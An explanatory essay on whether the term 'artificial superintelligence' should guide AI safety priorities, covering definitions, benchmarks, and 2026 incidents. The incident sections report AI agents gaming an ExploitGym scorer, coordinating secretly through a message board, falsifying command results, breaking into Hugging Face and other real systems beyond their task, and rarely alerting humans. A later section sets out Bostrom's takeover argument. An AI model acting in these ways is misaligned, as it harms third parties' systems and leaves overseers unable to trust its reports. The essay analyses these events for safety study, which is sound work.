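# Does the label "artificial superintelligence" matter for AI safety priorities?

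## What "artificial superintelligence" means and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that require thought when people do them, such as translating a letter, playing chess or finding a bug in a program. For most of the field's history, each system did one job. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT do many jobs, because developers train them on a vast body of text and then tune them for conversation, coding and other work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive domains.

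AI safety is, roughly, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems. The people who fund and carry out this work have to set priorities, and they disagree about how much the prospect of artificial superintelligence (ASI) should guide them. Some think that the systems of 2026 are reason enough for the work and that talk of superintelligence only confuses it. Others think that machines far more capable than people pose a separate problem, and that studying today's products alone would not prepare anyone for it. They disagree partly about facts about AI and partly about the label itself: what it refers to, whether anything yet fits it, and what would change if people stopped using it.

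### From Good's machine to ASI

The statistician Irving John Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good nevertheless favoured building one early, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on it.

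The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant any intellect that far outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking they care about. This definition is slightly looser than Good's, which requires outdoing the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, without exception. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, the AI researcher Flora Salim (2024) credits Bostrom's book with spreading the idea that such systems might one day take over the world.

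Neither man said how large the margin must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tries to quantify it. The paper places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people perform better with better tools, so a bar set by human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could build an ASI and use it to do the task, so they would never fall behind.

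Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system whose results a large group of people can no longer improve by helping. They dropped this test partly because the bar might be much higher and partly because readers would take it to mean that people had become obsolete. They concede that a system that matched experts in all areas without surpassing them would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, but they don't give that case a name.

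They can afford to be loose because they treat intelligence as a continuum. Two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a measure of it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ runs over every task that a computer could in principle set. V is the agent's expected reward on a task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks weigh more than complicated ones. The formula does not mark a point where AGI ends and ASI begins, and nobody can calculate a real system's exact score, because no general procedure exists for finding K. The measure supports the idea that "far more intelligent than people" means something, but a regulator or funder could not use it to tell when a machine has reached that level. Genewein and colleagues add that even an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics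 and the theory of computation limit every system.

### Levels of AGI

The widely cited scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks it does that well. Above the lowest AI level, the scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it rates a system's English prose against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

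| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
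| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | ASI, not yet achieved |

A general system's level is the standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI might still be superhuman at some of them. The placements in the table date from 2023, when chatbots wrote short essays competently but did mathematics and factual work badly. ASI is the bottom right-hand cell. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is superhuman but is not ASI, because it does only one thing. The table's bar for ASI is lower than the one in *From AGI to ASI*. A system that outperformed every individual at nearly everything would meet the table's definition,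 even if an entire research field could outperform it.

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for their scale. They left open which tasks to include and declined to say what share a system must pass, beyond a guess that it would be very high and probably short of 100 percent. Salim uses the image generator DALL-E to show how much a system's rating depends on these choices. DALL-E might rank as Virtuoso, because it makes pictures that 99 percent of people could not, or as Emerging, because it draws mangled hands that no person would. *Levels of AGI* rates DALL-E 2 as Expert.

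Critics have found further gaps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general, with nothing between. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in five steps, one of which is success across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no institution has a set procedure for revising Morris and colleagues' levels or choosing the benchmarks, so whoever applies the levels has discretion at the point where a decision depends on them.

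*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. This objection is stronger against AGI than against ASI, because if a machine outperforms everyone, it doesn't matter which person it is compared with. Both terms still depend on which tasks are chosen and what tools the humans may use.

### GPT-6 Astra and the uneven profile

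GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, scores higher on mathematics problems far beyond most people than on games that people can solve. OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve every one of them. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, writes that players must explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a score of 62.7 percent for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

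The figure needs care because it comes from one of two harnesses, the software that passes a model the state of the game and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long exchanges. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the adapter. TNW reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above the same model at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from what the model can remember between moves. Other models show the same pattern. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the vendor's own harness, against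 an official 30.16 percent.

There is a fair case that Astra has this weakness, since people need no adapter to remember what they did a minute ago, and a fair case that it does not, since customers always use the model with its memory software. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt of the foundation, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, judged that Astra had in effect reached human parity on this benchmark. Whether the 62.7 percent figure counts against the label depends on whether the label applies to a model or to a whole product, and none of the definitions above specifies which.

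Performance can also be uneven within a single field. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, two tests of breaking into software, according to OpenAI figures relayed by Willison, a software developer. These scores don't show whether Astra is better or worse than people, since 42 percent on a sufficiently hard test might be more than any expert could manage. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that the model scored so low on the benchmark's games after solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

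Researchers call such profiles jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure them. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ, and compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at a limit such as plus or minus 3, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. It is 0 for a model that is above people, or below them, by the same z value on every task.

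The paper's worked example uses two tasks. On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test of visual puzzles, it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives z = −1.02. The average of the two z-scores is 0.49, about half a standard deviation above the human average, which describes neither result. The index is 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, the average is 1.38 and the index falls to 0.91. The paper makes clear that two tasks only illustrate the method, but the example shows how a single rank can hide large differences between tasks. With z-scores capped at 3, a model just above the 99.9th percentile of humans also gets the same score as one beyond any human's reach,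 so the measure can't distinguish between levels of performance in the range that "superintelligence" refers to.

The label still has meaning despite this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) answers the objection that jaggedness leaves no coherent threshold to forecast by arguing that a definition requiring expert performance on *all* tasks stays coherent however uneven the progress. It is harder to judge how close a system is to that threshold. A system that surpasses people in 80 percent of domains may be close or far, depending on what the remaining 20 percent contains. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues also keep the concept of AGI and treat it as the floor above which a model's strengths rise. They allow that unevenness may be temporary, since a system that can teach itself might fix its own gaps.

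Later releases have not settled the dispute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its moment) and finds it cleverer than before but less useful in many ways. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points, but the index ranks models against each other and does not show how they compare with people. Even the meaning of AGI, the lower term, remains unsettled. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted on 28 October that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work. No published score comes close to showing an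 ASI that could defeat a whole research field for a decade. Under the looser definitions, whether a model counts as ASI depends on the tasks, the human comparison, the harness and the pass mark, and nobody has the authority to set them.

### What counts as AI safety

"AI safety" is no better defined than "artificial superintelligence". In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest account, which they call the Safety Conception. On this account, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as on terrorism or machines that escape human control. It excludes some moral questions about AI, such as who may legitimately hold power through it, when these are not about reducing harm.

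The two philosophers argue that many people in the field profess something like this but act on a narrower idea, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. Under it, safety research deals only or mainly with disasters from future systems. The philosophers cite definitions and mission statements as evidence. One group of prominent researchers describes the AI safety problem as the threat of human extinction or lasting disempowerment, especially from systems more intelligent than people. The researcher Richard Ngo begins an introduction to the subject with the worry that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs. Under this conception, who belongs to the field depends on the idea behind the label. Under another rival, the Engineering Conception, safety research includes only work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as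 identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. That would exclude much of the theory about superintelligence, including Bostrom's.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about what counts as AI safety because it affects whom researchers read and work with, whom politicians consult as experts, and how the field sets its priorities. They recommend the Safety Conception because it lets each effort compete on its merits. Their quotations show that some influential people use the term more narrowly, but not how common that usage is or how much funding is allocated according to it. Their proposal also doesn't settle how to rank these efforts, since someone could accept that work on bias is fully part of AI safety and still argue that most of the budget should go to preparing for ASI.

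### Three positions on the label

On one view, present risks are enough to justify safety work, and the label should be dropped. AI systems already cause harm and show dangerous abilities in tests, so the case for safety work can rest on what people can observe. Appealing to superintelligence makes that case depend on a forecast that sceptics can reject, and draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Salim partly agrees. She sees no need to worry in the short term about superintelligent machines taking over, and lists nearer risks such as over-trust, emotional attachment to chatbots and mass job loss. But she still uses the term and thinks safe superintelligence is feasible.

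Defenders of the label reply that superintelligence is a separate problem that needs its own name. People can now check much of what an AI system does and can usually stop it. A system that outthinks its overseers at nearly everything might deceive them or resist correction, and experience with weaker systems might be a poor guide to it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes superintelligence even from full AGI. Its minimum picture of superintelligence is many AGIs, each far more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating superbly. *Levels of AGI* gives the defenders some support. Based on judgement rather than measurement, it expects risks below the Expert level to come mostly from what people do with AI, and many concerns about human extinction to arise at the Exceptional and ASI levels.

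Another group would replace the label with specific capabilities. They hold that safety depends on whether a system can help make a weapon, break into a power grid or escape its operators' control, and that a system might do one of these long before it exceeds people at everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking several dimensions of capability instead of one threshold. The jaggedness paper partly supports this, warning that anyone who watches only a model's general level may miss a sudden spike in one dangerous skill. But it also makes the main counter-argument, which is that planning a biological attack takes reasoning, technical knowledge and practical planning together, so a list of separate skills may understate the danger from a model that is improving at everything.

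Some of the disagreement goes away once people specify what they are using the label for, because it has several uses and may be needed for only some of them.

The label "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) can serve as a premise, as in Bostrom's argument that an ASI would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The label matters to that argument only if the conclusion fails for a weaker kind of AI. The label can also guide research, by leading scientists to look for methods that would still work on a system whose answers no person can check. This substantially changes their plans only if methods built for present systems would fail on such a system.

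Funders use the label differently, as an input when they compare causes. They weigh forecasts of when ASI might arrive, the size of the possible loss and the good that extra money could do, and a small change in one of these may reorder their priorities. Lawmakers can write the label into law, so that duties begin once a system meets the definition. For that they need a test that an inspector can apply and a court can review, which *Levels of AGI* does not provide.

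In public use, the label can change what voters fear, what journalists cover and what politicians promise, even without a test for what qualifies and even when its users mean quite different things by it. Since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

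## What AI systems already do that calls for safety work

People who would drop the label "artificial superintelligence" say that the systems of 2026 are already dangerous enough to justify safety work. The evidence for this varies in strength. AI systems have already hurt people or broken into computers, but some dangerous abilities have appeared only in tests, and one careful trial found almost no sign of the ability it was testing for.

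### Everyday harms and espionage

Criminals use AI for ordinary fraud. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup confirmed that fraudsters had faked its senior staff on a video call to persuade an employee in Hong Kong to send them about $25 million. People also use AI to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats both as established harms but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

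AI can also cause harm that nobody intended. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's security video. Shortly before, the US standards agency NIST had found that many such programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. This kind of software does a single job, so the case for fixing it doesn't depend on superintelligence or even AGI.

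Several public databases collect such cases, including one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), consists of an AI-generated summary and a note on why the event counts as an incident, under a warning that none of it represents the OECD's official views. These databases are good evidence that a kind of harm occurs but a poor measure of how much, because a rising count may reflect more harm or just more reporting.

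In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up login details, so the group had to check its results. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but the company had little to gain from announcing that foreign spies had used its product, unless it wanted to show how capable the product was.

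### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. An agent is a model that can run commands and work through a long task with little supervision. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

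OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The company wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the models write out before they act. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in shared internal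 software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The 22 percent is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because the estimate is too high or because models had solved some of the other tasks in unintended ways.

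Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. The scorer in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have just submitted it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they tried to make a false solution look genuine.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. The evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

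The attack raised no scores, but the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had administrator control of one of its research clusters. A security alert that day started an inquiry that led OpenAI to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a week after that attack had ended.

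### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest case dated from April. The models had been given a similar exercise, which was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test.

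Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and it never revised that conclusion.

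An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it worked out that the target was real, and it stopped.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds somewhat encouraging, but it warns that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight, because the evidence for two of the three models comes from a single run each, and each model faced a different scenario. A better test would put all three models in the same situation many times and count how often each one stops.

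### Insecure tests or unwanted behaviour

One reading of these incidents is that the companies ran hazardous tests, telling models to break into systems without properly isolating the test environments or monitoring them closely enough. The other is that the models behaved in ways their developers did not want and might do so again elsewhere. Better isolation and monitoring would address the security failures, but unwanted behaviour also has to be addressed in training.

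In July Anthropic leaned towards the first reading. It judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its developers want), and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had orders to attack and false information about where they were, which explains how the attacks began but does not fully explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after writing that its target was real. In two of the four runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. That may have been an honest mistake, but few people would excuse a person who reasoned that way about somebody else's database.

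Plenty of evidence also points to poor security at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity grew so heavy that it knocked out the shared software. The people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. They repaired the software, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

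OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved that system's ability to catch this kind of behaviour during its investigation. The company also reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT but less so about large deployments, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and some could still compromise infrastructure even at a rate a hundred times lower.

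Early accounts also described the agents fairly mildly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read a few weeks later are harder to explain as an innocent misunderstanding. Agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part. Ethical objections sometimes stopped a specific action but rarely held back the attack as a whole. In one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

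Some agents also falsified the recorded results of commands, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7 percent). All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers, but people would have had to rely on the same transcripts.

The agents' help for one another is the hardest behaviour to explain as excessive zeal for an assigned task. Some agents deliberately spoiled their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training that taught models to work in teams. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI therefore blames both the model's behaviour and the company's own missing safeguards.

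The Hugging Face case is best explained by both weak security and the agents' behavior. The agents got out because the test environment had weaknesses, which they found because they kept trying to complete impossible tasks. Either secure isolation or a model that stopped and reported that its task was broken would probably have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's cases look more like security failures, though the one involving Opus 4.7 is a partial exception.

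The outside investigators cannot say how much each cause contributed. Their terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also could not run the main model. Because most transcripts were extremely long, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, although the same model had powered some of the attackers. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any tally of the agents' goals.

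There is some evidence that the behaviour was not limited to one model or company. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The rate of incidents per thousand runs, which is needed to compare models or years, is much less clear.

### Network attacks and laboratory work

Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before it harms anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a mock computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that AI had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May it reported 6 of 10.

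Because the steps form a chain, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. Suppose all 32 steps are independent and a model has the same chance p of completing each one, so its chance of finishing is p³². A completion rate of 30 percent corresponds to p = 0.963 and a rate of 60 percent to p = 0.984, so a model could double its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from roughly 4 percent to 2 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, so the calculation only illustrates why such scores may jump.

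Ten runs is also a small sample. If nothing had changed between April and May, a rise this large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. The results do show that a model can sometimes complete the whole chain, which matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Still, a mock network is easier to study than a real one, where defenders may notice and respond. The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to think these skills work outside the laboratory, although hundreds of agents pooled their efforts in that case.

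The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. A common worry is that a chatbot could guide someone without training through laboratory work that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

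With about 76 people in each group, these percentages amount to four people against five. The trial does not support the idea that the models of that time turned novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Participants with a model also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically reliable margin. The result gives no direct evidence about the stronger models of 2026, or about people who already have some training.

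What people have observed so far easily justifies safety work in cybersecurity, but hardly does in biology. One can still argue for precautions against biological misuse because the possible losses are so large and the models keep improving, but that argument relies on a forecast. Anyone who accepts it can't dismiss concerns about superintelligence merely because they also rely on a forecast. They can only object that the forecast about superintelligence is less certain or more remote.

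### What the evidence justifies

The incidents are a strong reason to improve security around tests, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. OpenAI now isolates risky work more strictly and requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It paused some training while it made these changes.

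The case for incident reporting is just as good. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's admission and identified all three of its own incidents, some of them months old, the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the breaches. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer. METR wants companies to log such events routinely and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings.

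Outside evaluation has become a little more independent since the summer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement could avoid some of the restrictions on the Hugging Face investigation, provided the evaluators can actually choose what to investigate.

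None of this shows that present systems are close to causing a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, though it said the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Two companies lost data and credentials to the Hugging Face agents and had to do a great deal of work as a result. Someone who ranks risks by the harm observed so far could reasonably put fraud or intimate deepfakes above the risk from such agents.

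The incidents provide a less direct argument for research on how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves. Wijk and colleagues relied on an AI model to examine other AI models, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had deceived them. However, they needed it because there was too much to read, and they considered its judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even so, they found its work hard to check because both the transcripts and its reports on them were difficult to interpret, and they missed some of its errors for a while. Such checks might not work at all on a system that reasons better than any person, but nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 tests that situation. A funder could learn every lesson of the Hugging Face case, pay for monitors and secure test environments, and still see no need for this research unless they also expected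 much more capable systems.

A ban on building superintelligence is even harder to justify from these events. Fairly ordinary precautions might have prevented all of them, which is a reason to take those precautions. Supporters of a ban can answer that OpenAI kept testing despite weeks of warning, and that Anthropic did not notice live internet connections for months. If well-funded companies neglect ordinary precautions now, it is hard to trust them with something more dangerous. This inference is fair and does not require a theory of how a superintelligent machine would behave, but it does depend on how much worse the same carelessness would be with a more capable system.

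## Whether the argument for catastrophe needs superintelligence

According to an older argument, carelessness with a superintelligence could end human history. Bostrom put it briefly in 2002. People might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to destroy them, and its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so. The full argument, which he developed in his 2014 book, has roughly five steps:

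1. People build an AI system far more capable than themselves.
2. The system pursues goals that differ from what people want.
3. More resources and protection from being switched off would help it reach almost any goal, so it seeks power over people.
4. Because it is far more capable than people, it gains that power and nobody can take it back.
5. It uses the power in ways that kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future.

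Superintelligence appears in the first and fourth steps. If something weaker could fill those two places, the argument would not need the label.

### The classic argument

Bostrom supports the second step with his orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. A machine could be extremely good at finding ways to achieve its goals even if those goals didn't include human welfare.

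Present training methods give a more practical reason. Developers train a system by rewarding it for doing well, without writing down its goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what the developers want. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect points instead of trying to win. Second, a system may learn a habit that works in training and keep it where it is useless. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

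The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain subgoals are useful for many different final goals. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells an example that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. It would do this because more computers would help with the proof, not out of malice toward people.

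In the fourth step, the machine wins. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises Bostrom's description of such a machine. It could hack software across the world, manipulate people, grow rich quickly and invent cheap weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, so a system's eventual goals would be odd side effects of its training, and few of the goals it might have would require living people. They also think people would lose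 any conflict with it, even though nobody can predict how, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. In their view, people would have only one chance to build a superintelligence safely.

The second and third steps would apply to any system that plans well in pursuit of a goal. Superintelligence matters most to the fourth step, because a somewhat weaker machine might try to take power and fail.

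### Whether AI would improve itself that far

The first step needs its own argument, since no superintelligence exists. The philosopher David Chalmers developed one from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if people build human-level AI, AI that surpasses most humans will follow soon after, and then AI far beyond any human, unless something interrupts the process. His argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

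Bostrom's version expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is the quality-weighted effort to improve it, and R is how hard it is to improve. Once AI systems do most of the work themselves, O should grow in proportion to I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if R stays constant, and linearly if R rises in proportion to I. If R rises faster than I, growth slows.

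Small differences in these assumptions can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor 10 percent better than itself. After 100 generations, the latest system is nearly 14,000 times better than the original. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

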